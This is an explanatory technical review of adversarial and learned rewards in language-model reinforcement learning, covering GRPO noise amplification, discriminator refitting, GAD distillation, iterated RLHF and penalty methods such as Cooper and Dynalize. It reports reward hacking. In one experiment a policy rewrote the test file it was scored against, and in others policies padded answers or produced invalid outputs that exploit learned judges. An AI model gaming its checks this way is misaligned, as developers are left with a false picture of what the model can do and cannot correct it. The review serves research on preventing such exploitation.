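### How standardising rewards enlarges noise

Many developers of language models now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the weight of each answer in the update, called its advantage, as

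$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where r̄ and s_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Implementations usually add a small constant to s_r to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose a saturated discriminator scores four answers 0.0010, 0.0011, 0.0009 and 0.0010. Their mean is 0.0010 and their standard deviation is 0.00007, so if the constant added to the denominator is negligible, the advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation undoes the vanishing gradient because it rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, but it does this whether or not the differences between scores are meaningful.

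A discriminator's errors are a fixed function of the output until the next refit, so they accumulate over many updates, whereas fresh random noise would largely cancel. If the discriminator scores answers with an extra comma 0.0001 higher, it does so every time, and standardising the scores scales this tiny difference up into a full-sized training signal that consistently favours commas.

Standardisation also reduces the differences among the three rewards but doesn't remove them. For logits of −10, −9, −8 and −7, the logit and log D both give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. −log(1−D) gives −0.91, −0.68, −0.05 and 1.65, so the top-scoring answer gets most of the reinforcement and errors in its score matter most.

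*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Wang trained language models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for correctly predicting the next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in this bonus, and standardisation cancelled its coefficient. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 therefore gave advantages of similar size, and in all three runs the success rate ended at 1% or below. In the collapsed runs, the policies settled into situations where they could predict every observation but made no progress on the task. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of training without the bonus. The bonus came from a fixed rule, not a discriminator, but the algebra is the same for any small reward that dominates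 the variation within a group.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in image generation, where reward models often gave nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt. As training continued, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. The paper's method instead compares the images in pairs and uses each image's win rate as its reward. This reduced the exploitation and improved the match between images and prompts. Win rates still produce full-sized advantages for nearly identical images, so the benefit depends on the comparisons being more reliable than the scores.

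When the scores are exactly equal, however, every r_i − r̄ is zero and the group contributes nothing. *PAPO* (2026) measured this with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. As the model improved, the proportion of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. A saturated discriminator seldom produces exact ties, so it is more likely to add noise than to produce zero advantages. The constant in the denominator does little to reduce this noise at 10⁻⁶, the default in Wang's experiments, since it would only lower the advantage of 1.41 in the example to 1.39. The Dr. GRPO variant, which omits the division, would leave an advantage of 0.0001.

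### A flat safety score beside a task reward

The advantages change again when developers add the discriminator's score to a task reward. Suppose the first two of the four answers succeed at the task and earn 1, while the other two fail and earn 0. After the saturated scores are added, the advantages are within 0.0001 of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the successful answers are harmful, the policy learns to produce more of them. If all four answers succeed, the task rewards cancel and the noise in the safety scores again determines the advantages. Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem, because a success still earns more than a failure when both are multiplied by 0.001.

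Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the general rule. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the example, this is 0.00007/0.5, or about 0.00014. They observed the imbalance when training models to translate into Japanese with a reward for accuracy and a more variable reward for readability. With a Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one case the model wrote easy English instead of Japanese. A separate judge preferred its translations to those of the original model only 35.6% of the time.

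To fix this, they standardise each reward separately before adding them, which raised that figure to 68.8%. This works when both rewards carry information, but if the safety score is saturated, its noise would have as much influence as the task reward in every group. Rescaling can change how much the policy responds to the discriminator, but it cannot recover distinctions the discriminator failed to make.

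Accuracy and AUC don't reveal this failure. If reference answers score 0.999 and the policy's answers score about 0.001, the discriminator's accuracy is 100% and its AUC is 1, but neither number measures differences among the policy's own answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if its scores vary too little. *GLARE* (2026), a method for forecasting social behaviour, addresses a related imbalance by using a 3-billion-parameter discriminator instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, whose training loss fell much faster. It also notes that a wide margin between human and generated text doesn't show that the rewards distinguish useful variations within the generated text. Developers should therefore track the spread of the safety score within each group and test whether higher-scoring answers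 are safer.

### Making the sources overlap

Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs makes the real and generated data overlap, so the discriminator can no longer separate them perfectly. Suppose the real data are always 0 and the generator always outputs d. Without noise, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for any d other than 0. If developers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to both, the two distributions become bell curves with a KL divergence of d²/2, which is 0.5 nats at d = 1 and 0.005 at d = 0.1. The optimal discriminator's logit then has a slope of −d, which pushes the generator towards 0 and weakens as d approaches 0.

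Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a small divergence between the noisy distributions also guarantees that the original ones are close:

$$W(p,q) \le 2\sqrt{V} + 2C\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{noisy}}\,\|\,q_{\text{noisy}})}$$

Here V is the variance of the noise, C is the diameter of a region containing all the noisy outputs, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. Developers can reduce the first term by gradually lowering the noise and the second by training the GAN. With enough noise, they can also train the discriminator to its optimum without losing the gradient. They also need to add noise to the generator's samples when updating the generator. Otherwise, training does not correct the discriminator's errors that lie exactly on the generator's thin surface, and the generator can exploit them to produce meaningless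 images that score well.

Hausman and colleagues found that the most effective way to control their discriminator was to add Gaussian noise to its inputs and reduce the noise as the policy improved. This is a practical observation, not a controlled comparison. For text, developers would have to add noise to each token's numerical representation or replace words at random, which could hide harmful content from the discriminator. A safe answer may differ from a dangerous one by a single digit in a dose. Noise strong enough to hide a ten-word stock phrase that identifies the policy would probably hide that digit too.

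Supervised training on good answers before reinforcement learning also makes the sources more alike. Razin and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the number of prompts with nearly uniform rewards. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on only 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

### Warm-up and adaptive updates

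Developers can also control how fast the discriminator learns. An untrained discriminator gives arbitrary scores, so it needs some training before the policy relies on it, but too much training leads to saturation. For story-writing and program repair, Damani and colleagues train only the discriminator for the first 20 steps. After that, they update it only when its accuracy on the policy's latest batch falls below a threshold. They also exclude any output that fails its correctness check, so the discriminator can't tell the sources apart by obvious mistakes alone.

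The music study by Wu and colleagues used a similar schedule and reported the results in more detail. The policy must choose each chord without knowing the melody note that will sound with it. It first learned from existing songs, then went through 1,000 PPO updates. Its reward was the sum of a learned coherence score, rule-based penalties for faults such as invalid sequences and long silences, and −log(1−D).

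For the first 200 policy updates, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once every five steps, or 40 times. After that, they updated it only when the average of −log(1−D) over the last three steps exceeded 1.0. If all outputs score alike, this corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator stayed frozen until it scored the policy's chords as more likely real than generated. It was updated only 27 times in the remaining 800 steps. The schedule suits the reward because −log(1−D) is far from flat at scores around 0.63. They also used training labels slightly less extreme than 0 and 1 to reduce overfitting.

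They measured harmony by how often the melody note belonged to the chord, and diversity by the effective number of distinct chord patterns:

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen dataset | Diversity, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| New system without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
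| New system with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought diversity close to that of the original songs without reducing harmony. Averaged over three training runs, diversity on the test songs was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a difference well above the variation between runs. Harmony rose by 0.02, about as much as it varied between runs with the discriminator. When Dr. GRPO replaced PPO, the discriminator also raised diversity, from 16.9 to 26.6.

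The discriminator helped even more when the policy played with a learned melody partner that adapted to it. Harmony rose from 0.540 to 0.648 and diversity from 5.7 to 12.9, although the supervised model did at least as well on both measures here. Twelve experienced musicians then played live with the supervised model, ReaLchords and the new system. They gave the new system the highest average rating on all three questions. Its advantage over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and sense of control, but not for how well the chords matched the melody. These ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the musicians did not try the version without a discriminator, and ReaLchords also had different training data and no bonus for varied output.

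The result also depended on the rest of the reward. Doubling the discriminator's weight reduced harmony from 0.497 to 0.456. Letting the discriminator see the melody reduced harmony to 0.467 and diversity to 23.5, which Wu and colleagues suspect was due to memorisation. When they removed the rule-based penalties, the policy learned to produce structurally invalid chord sequences, even though the discriminator was still part of the reward and should have easily distinguished them from real songs. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences fixed this. This is a reason for safety developers to keep explicit rules against any harm they can specify.

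Wu and colleagues did not compare their adaptive schedule with regular updates throughout, so the study supports the adversarial reward more strongly than the schedule. Freezing the discriminator can prevent further saturation but cannot reverse it. If all scores are already close to zero, the average stays below the threshold and the policy is left with a flat reward. The average can also hide exploitation through a minority of outputs. If 10% of the outputs get a mistaken score of 0.99 and the rest get 0.3, the average reward is 0.78. The discriminator then stays frozen while the policy learns to produce more of the overrated outputs.

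## Does refitting on the policy's own outputs stop the exploitation?

Refitting can correct errors that a frozen discriminator would keep. When the discriminator overrates an output, the policy produces it more often, and each copy helps lower that output's score at the next refit. Because the training examples are labeled by source, nobody has to notice the error for it to be corrected. But the correction comes late, because the policy must exploit the error many times before the refit data contain much evidence of it.

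### Generative Adversarial Distillation

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, provides the clearest test with language models. It introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which Ma and colleagues later modified. The teacher is GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that supplies only text. The students are three Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an added component that turns the last token's internal representation into a score.

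Both models first warm up for one pass through the data. The student learns from the teacher's answers by supervised training, and the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. Two adversarial passes follow, in which the student samples eight answers to each of about 200,000 prompts. The pairwise loss described earlier, −log σ(teacher's score − student's score), trains the discriminator to score the teacher's answer above each of the student's, and GRPO uses the scores of the eight answers as rewards.

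Ye and colleagues tested the warm-up by removing each half of it for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Another model, GPT-4o, rated the student's answers against its own, with 50 meaning that the two were equally good:

| Training | Prompts like the training data | Three other prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD with full warm-up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
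| GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, GAD did worse than supervised training alone. Ye and colleagues attribute both losses to imbalance, since an unprepared discriminator gives uninformative scores and an unprepared student is too easy to recognise. Doubling the discriminator's size also lowered the score, from 50.8 to 50.5.

Ye and colleagues also compared refitting with a frozen discriminator. They trained a student by supervised learning, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to the test prompts averaged 329. PARED's frozen discriminator had failed in the same way. Ye and colleagues describe training with refitting as stable for thousands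 of steps, with no sign of exploitation. The full schedule has about 2,400 steps, a third of them warm-up.

This is good evidence that refitting can remove a large, conspicuous error, but weak evidence about safety, because the discriminator was trained to reward resemblance to the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. If the teacher gave a harmful answer, the discriminator would learn to reward similar ones. Ye and colleagues did not measure harm.

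The evidence on length is also less reassuring than the comparison suggests. Ye and colleagues selected the reported version of each student partly for acceptable answer length, so their results can't show how far length drifted during training. Even in the selected versions, all five students' average answer length moved away from the teacher's on prompts like the training data. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's average rose from 345 tokens to 414. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so some of the improvement may be due to longer answers. However, in nearly all comparisons, human annotators also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and rejected them less than 30% of the time.

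### When the policy can edit its own test

An experiment by Damani and colleagues is closer to safety training. They gave a model arithmetic puzzles and asked it to return a program with the solution, along with an unchanged test file. The training reward ran the returned program against the returned test file, so the model could earn it by rewriting the test. When they trained on this reward alone, the policy abandoned the puzzles and edited the tests. KL penalties towards the supervised model left the hacking rate above 96% at every strength they tried. When they multiplied the reward by a refit discriminator's score, the hacking rate ended at 1%, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved rose from 20% to 60%.

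Hacking still increased around step 30 of this run, then fell back to near zero, probably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to classify it as policy output. This correction depended on the hack being easy to recognise and much rarer in the reference data than in the policy's outputs, and on multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them.

About 10% of the demonstrations also contained hacks. A perfect discriminator would have started to favour hacking once the policy's rate fell below that level, so the final rate of 1% is lower than the theory predicts. Damani and colleagues warn that their method will not always prevent reward hacking.

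### Overshooting in both directions

Refitting can make training swing back and forth even if the discriminator is perfect. In the earlier example with two outputs, the reference produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and a policy trained against a frozen ratio overshoots towards A. Suppose the policy has reached 99% A and 1% B when the developers refit. The score of A minus the score of B is now

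$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.99}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.01} = -3.21$$

so B scores 3.21 higher than A. This is the right direction, because the policy produces too little B. But the score stays fixed until the next refit, so B keeps its advantage even after its share passes 20%.

To see when this leads to swings, suppose each update multiplies an output's probability by e^(α × score) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight 1/α towards the policy at the last refit. Let z be the log of A's probability divided by B's. The target for z is log 4, and each update gives

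$$z_{\text{new}} - \log 4 = (1-\alpha)(z-\log 4)$$

An α between 1 and 2 overshoots the target by less each time, an α of exactly 2 overshoots by the same amount forever, and a larger α overshoots by more each time. Starting from 99%, the policy's share of A changes as follows:

| α | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 89.9% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
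| 1.5 | 44.6% | 89.9% | 72.8% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 99% | 13.9% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 99.98% | 0.008% |

Updates between refits add up, so five updates with α = 0.5 have the same effect as one with α = 2.5. Developers can therefore avoid these swings by taking smaller steps or refitting more often. But a real discriminator adjusts only partly at each refit, and this lag can cause swings even when the steps are small.

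Overshooting is more dangerous when the rare output is harmful. In the earlier case, 2% of the reference data and 0.1% of the policy's answers are harmful. A single update with α = 2 raises the policy's harmful share to 29%, and the next one returns it to 0.1%. The average over the run is therefore a poor guide to the policy developers would get by stopping at a particular step.

Ma and colleagues found possible signs of overshooting when they ran GAD themselves. Before each of 748 discriminator updates, they measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the student. Its accuracy averaged 89.4% but fell below 50% six times, with a minimum of 41.4%, meaning that it scored the student's answer higher more often than the teacher's. In the two-output example, a discriminator fitted when the policy produced A 20% of the time has a similar accuracy of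 40.5% once the policy produces A 99% of the time, counting ties as half. Ma and colleagues note that their measurement reflects changes in both the student and the discriminator, so it cannot establish the cause.

### Failures that drop out of the training data

Suppose a policy now produces a particular failure only once in 10,000 outputs. If each refit uses 256 outputs, only about one refit in 40 includes an example. If the failure is also absent from the reference data, almost nothing in training keeps its score low. The formula p/(p + q) gives no value when p and q are both zero, and every score gives the same training loss.

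Neural networks tend to lose old abilities while learning new ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its possible effect with a GAN that had to reproduce eight clusters of points. The generator put all its samples in one cluster until the discriminator learned to reject them, then moved clockwise to another, and eventually returned to the first. Liang and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had forgotten the generator's earlier samples.

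The abandoned clusters contained real data, so even a perfect discriminator refit only on the latest samples would score them highly. Forgetting is therefore not the only possible explanation. Ma and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a student answers a question first with a fabricated claim and later with an unhelpful refusal. Once refusals replace the fabrications, refitting gives the discriminator little evidence against fabrications, and the student may return to them.

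Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, treat each new version of the generator as a new task for the discriminator. They find that the discriminator forgets more when the tasks differ more, and that this forgetting can prevent training from converging. Large policy updates may therefore cause forgetting as well as overshooting.

Liang and colleagues' remedy makes it costly to change the parameters that mattered for recognising earlier samples. It adds the penalty

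$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

where θ_i* is the earlier value of parameter i, F_i measures how important it was, and λ sets the strength. Older penalties fade over time, since the first versions of a discriminator are usually poor and preserving them would prevent learning. The method improved generated images and captions. A more direct approach is to keep older outputs in the training data.

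### Good outputs labelled as bad

With source labels, even an excellent policy output is a negative example. Thanh-Tung and colleagues therefore describe the GAN training set as containing many mislabelled examples. A perfect discriminator can still separate safe answers from harmful ones despite these labels. In the earlier example, where 700 of the policy's 1,000 answers are safe, it scores safe answers at 0.59 and harmful ones at 0.

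But learning to detect harm lowers a real discriminator's loss by less as the policy improves. When 30% of the policy's answers are harmful, scoring answers by harm gives an average loss 0.117 lower than scoring every answer 1/2. When 1% are harmful, the difference is only 0.003. Scoring answers by a stock phrase that appears in all of the policy's answers and none of the reference answers lowers the loss by 0.693 in both cases.

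Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in a simulated grid world, where an agent follows instructions such as putting a green ball next to a red key. They ran ordinary adversarial imitation, then repeated it after removing the agent's successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent itself never received the true reward. With a few thousand demonstrations per task, the success rates were:

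| Task | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation | Successes removed from negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| Pick up an object | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% |

With 64 times as many demonstrations, ordinary adversarial imitation reached 94.9% to 98.7%, and removing the successes added at most 2.5 percentage points. False negatives are therefore most harmful when reference data are scarce, as they often are in safety training. This filtering requires a way to recognise success, so it is a diagnostic tool.

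Żołna and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't need such a judge. They paired each of the agent's attempts with a randomly chosen wrong instruction, so that nearly all the pairs were failures. Combined with a second discriminator that learned to recognise unfinished demonstrations, this raised all three success rates above 96%. This method would be less useful for safety, because a safe answer paired with the wrong question is still harmless, so the discriminator would learn to detect irrelevant answers rather than harmful ones.

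Leaving the policy's outputs out of the discriminator's negatives is risky too. When Żołna and colleagues made the negatives only from demonstrations paired with wrong instructions, success on the hardest task was 53.1% with the full set of demonstrations, compared with 94.9% for ordinary adversarial imitation. The agent was apparently exploiting the discriminator.

### Treating policy outputs as unlabelled

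Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the policy's outputs as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad. Let η be the share of good outputs, and suppose that these look like the reference data. The average loss from labelling all the policy's outputs negative then has two parts, one from the good outputs and one from the bad. The reference data provide an estimate of the first part, and subtracting it leaves the loss on the bad outputs alone. Apart from a small tolerance, the discriminator minimises

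$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[-\ln D] + \max\Big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\ln(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[-\ln(1-D)]\Big)$$

Without the maximum, the optimal score is ηp/q. In the example with 700 safe answers, η is 0.7, so safe answers score 0.7 × 1/0.7 = 1 instead of 0.59, and harmful answers still score 0.

The maximum prevents overfitting. If a discriminator scored every reference answer near 1 and every policy answer near 0, the difference inside the maximum would be strongly negative, which is impossible for a real average loss. Xu and Denil reverse the update when this happens. In effect, the discriminator has to give about a fraction η of the policy's outputs the same scores as reference data.

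On a simulated robot arm, the method came close to expert performance at lifting an object when given 50 demonstrations, and it clearly beat ordinary adversarial imitation at stacking blocks when given 200. In the lifting task, the ordinary discriminator increasingly rejected held-out demonstrations, while the new method's discriminator continued to accept them all.

The method depends on a good choice of η, the assumed share of the policy's outputs that are successes. The discriminator classified everything as failure when Xu and Denil set η too low, and everything as success when they set it too high. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. The correct value should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed. Getting η wrong is a serious problem in safety training, where 99% of a policy's answers may already be safe and an error of one percentage point would be as large as the whole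 harmful share.

The loss also doesn't specify which of the policy's outputs should count as good. Xu and Denil acknowledge that this depends on which patterns the classifier tends to learn. If style is easier to learn than harm, the classifier may accept harmful answers written in the right style and reject safe ones written in a different style.

They also used the method to limit exploitation of a fixed reward model. For this, they trained the discriminator to recognise situations like those in the reward model's training data, and the policy received no reward in any others. With the reward model alone, the robot arm collected high rewards after dropping the object, because its gripper was out of the camera's view. The discriminator removed the reward as soon as the gripper left view.

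### Later reports of instability

Ye and colleagues call GAD "highly reliable and robust", but later experiments provide stronger evidence for its gains than for its stability. Ma and colleagues also found that GAD improved on supervised training. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, GAD's average advantage ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on which model judged the answers.

GAD did much worse in mathematics. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. GAD improved accuracy on four sets of competition problems by 2 to 7 percentage points, compared with 18 to 38 when the teacher graded the student's answers directly. Saturation is a likely cause, because the student started far from the teacher. Style may also have been easier for the discriminator to learn than correctness,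 as in Damani and colleagues' program repairs.

In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that, for a given average student score, GAD's loss is lowest when the discriminator gives all the student's answers the same score. This is a problem because GRPO learns from the differences between these scores. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers average 0, the loss is 0.127 when both student answers score 0, but 0.181 when they score −1 and 1. In a run of 1,500 steps, about 8.5% of the groups of eight answers had a spread in scores below 15% of the overall spread, and GRPO's standardisation enlarges any noise in these groups. This share hardly changed during training, so refitting did not solve the problem.

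Instability can also appear when the policy gets close to the reference. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a language model to reason about whether an answer came from an expert or the policy, and used its verdict as the policy's reward. As the policy approached the expert, the verdicts became close to guesses. Training became unstable because guesses give random rewards of 0 and 1, whereas a discriminator that scores everything 1/2 gives a constant reward. To address this, they presented the expert's and the policy's answers side by side and allowed a verdict of "tie", which earns a fixed partial reward. They found this option crucial for performance, and also kept past answers in the training data to prevent forgetting. Damani and colleagues also report that engineering effort reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

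## What changes when new outputs are judged afresh for safety?

All the policy's outputs get the same source label, so only a safety label can directly show which of them are harmful. If 10% of the outputs are harmful, a correct safety label for a random output provides 0.47 bits of information on average, while the source label provides none because the developer already knows it.

Verdicts on random outputs become less informative as the policy improves. When only 1% of outputs are harmful, each verdict provides an average of 0.08 bits of information, and a person has to read an average of 100 outputs to find a harmful one. The value of fresh judgments therefore depends on which outputs the judge receives.

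### Human queries in robot learning

At fixed intervals, Singh and colleagues' system picked the camera image that the classifier had scored highest since the last query, and a person said whether it showed a success. This targets the false positives that cause exploitation. They found that a more common rule, asking about the cases where the classifier is least certain, did not work very well.

The chance of finding harmful outputs depends heavily on which outputs are judged. In an earlier example, 0.5% of the policy's outputs were harmful but got the highest scores. Judging 100 random outputs gives a 39% chance of finding at least one of these, while judging only the top-scoring output out of 1,000 gives a 99% chance.

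On a real robot arm, Singh and colleagues compared a fixed classifier with three classifiers that they updated during training. Each task started with 80 images of success:

| Task | Human queries | Fixed classifier | Source labels only | Human labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
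| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

These success rates come from ten trials each, so they are rough. Singh and colleagues also ran each method five times in simulation. Results varied a lot between runs when a method used only one kind of label, and much less when it used both.

The combined method adds an image to the reference data if the person judges it a "success". A "failure" verdict changes nothing, because the source labels already count that image as negative. Adding the successes addresses the false negatives that Żołna and colleagues measured, without giving the discriminator access to the true reward.

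A safety developer could likewise add approved answers from the policy to the reference data. But approving a harmful answer by mistake would teach the discriminator to reward it. Such mistakes are more likely with long answers than with pictures of a mug on a coaster.

### Four rounds of new preferences

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what happens when developers repeat the cycle of judging outputs, training a reward model and training the policy. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models used in training had 70 or 160 million.

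In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. A new reward model was trained on these choices, and the policy was then trained against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. The choices concern general quality, not safety, but they are fresh judgments of the latest policy's outputs.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was about 200 nats from the supervised model, and it eventually became negative. When each round's policy started from the supervised model, the gold score stayed positive at such distances by the fourth round, regardless of how Wolf and colleagues combined the preference data. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth in every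 version.

Average scores showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores on 2,000 unseen instructions, after giving both the same mean and variance. Within a round, the distributions first became more alike, then diverged again as the policy moved further away. New judgments make the reward model more accurate for the policy that produced the judged outputs, but the policy changes again over the next 6,000 steps.

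Training each reward model on the judgments from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, this version had 4,000 comparisons, while the version that used only the latest round had 1,000. A third version drew 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds and did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from having more data, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that more comparisons allow more optimisation. Old judgments also stay valid, because changing the policy doesn't change which of two answers is better. However, training the reward model takes more compute with every round.

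Combining the reward models helped less than pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues tried the average of all rounds' scores, the lowest score, and a single model with averaged parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the average score and the averaged parameters brought no clear gain over using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the average and the lowest score did much better, and by the fourth round they worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

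The starting policy mattered even more. Starting each round from the original supervised model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which leaves later training with few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. A better reward model does not by itself repair a policy that has already exploited a bad reward model, so developers should keep an earlier version of the policy to return to.

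The cycle isn't guaranteed to settle down. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges to such a model if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs and certain other conditions hold. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition on small changes. A similar oversensitivity causes the growing swings in the earlier two-output example.

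The same gold model labelled the training data and graded the results, so the experiment could not detect errors in that model's judgments. With human judges, errors in their judgments would enter the reward model at every round.

### Rule-based checks in Cooper

In mathematics, a program can judge new outputs with fewer resources by comparing each final answer with the known solution. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such a program to keep a reward model up to date. On a test set, 345 of the 360 answers the program accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers because it often failed to parse unusual formats, so its rejections were unreliable.

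Cooper therefore relies on the program mainly for positive examples. At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to a question, and the reward model scores them. Cooper picks one answer that the program accepts and has a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong result. The reward model learns to score the original above the altered version. If Cooper cannot build a valid pair, it skips the question.

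Training with a frozen reward model lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.5% to 24.8%, whereas training with Cooper raised it to 42.7%. When a Qwen policy was trained with a frozen reward model, its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 at about step 120, just as its accuracy on one benchmark began to collapse. With Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5.

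The frozen reward model was 89.4% accurate on a standard test of answer checking, and Cooper's stayed around 89.7% throughout training. Accuracy on a fixed test was therefore almost no help in predicting which reward model the policy would exploit.

Using the checking program alone as the reward gave the Llama policy an accuracy of 42.2%, only half a point below Cooper. Although the experiment is good evidence that updating the learned reward prevents collapse, it is weak evidence for using a learned reward where a reliable rule exists. Cooper also never uses the policy's own exploits as negative examples, so an exploit that resembles neither the accepted answers nor the altered ones could survive the updates. The method also needs a checker that can recognise at least some good outputs with near certainty. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this is an obstacle in other fields, and it is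 one for safety developers too.

### Penalties that a language model writes during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method designed for tasks without such a checker. To catch exploitation during training, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs and their reward scores every five steps. It looks for undesirable patterns in the outputs that scored above average for their prompt, and can then add one penalty, written as a short description, to a list. A smaller language model checks every output against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty is removed once the policy stops triggering it.

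Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on clinical counselling and on story writing, and measured quality with separate benchmarks:

| Reward | Counselling (1–6), best | Counselling, final | Stories (0–100), best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reward model's own scores, by contrast, were higher without the penalties on both tasks. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded these benchmarks, which could have biased the comparison. On counselling, however, two other judges rated the same conversations and found advantages for the penalties that were at least as large.

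Many of the exploits were harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A judge that reads one answer at a time would have little reason to mark down either. The model that proposes penalties reads many answers together, so it can detect the repetition.

Dynalize can also miss rare behaviour. Baldo and colleagues accept a penalty only if the sample contains evidence from at least two of its 16 prompts. If a behaviour appears at random in 10% of outputs, a sample has an 84% chance of meeting this condition. The chance falls to 4% if the behaviour appears in 1% of outputs, and to about one in 200,000 if it appears in one output in 10,000. Dynalize is therefore much better suited to widespread bad habits than to rare, serious harms. Baldo and colleagues also note that Dynalize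 cannot prevent a behaviour before it appears.

Both language models are learned judges, so a policy could exploit them too, for example by rewording a habit until it no longer fits the description. Each penalty is also fixed at 0.5, so a habit that raises the reward model's score by more than that and triggers only one penalty still increases the policy's total reward. Checking every output with a language model slows training, although the search for new penalties runs in the background.

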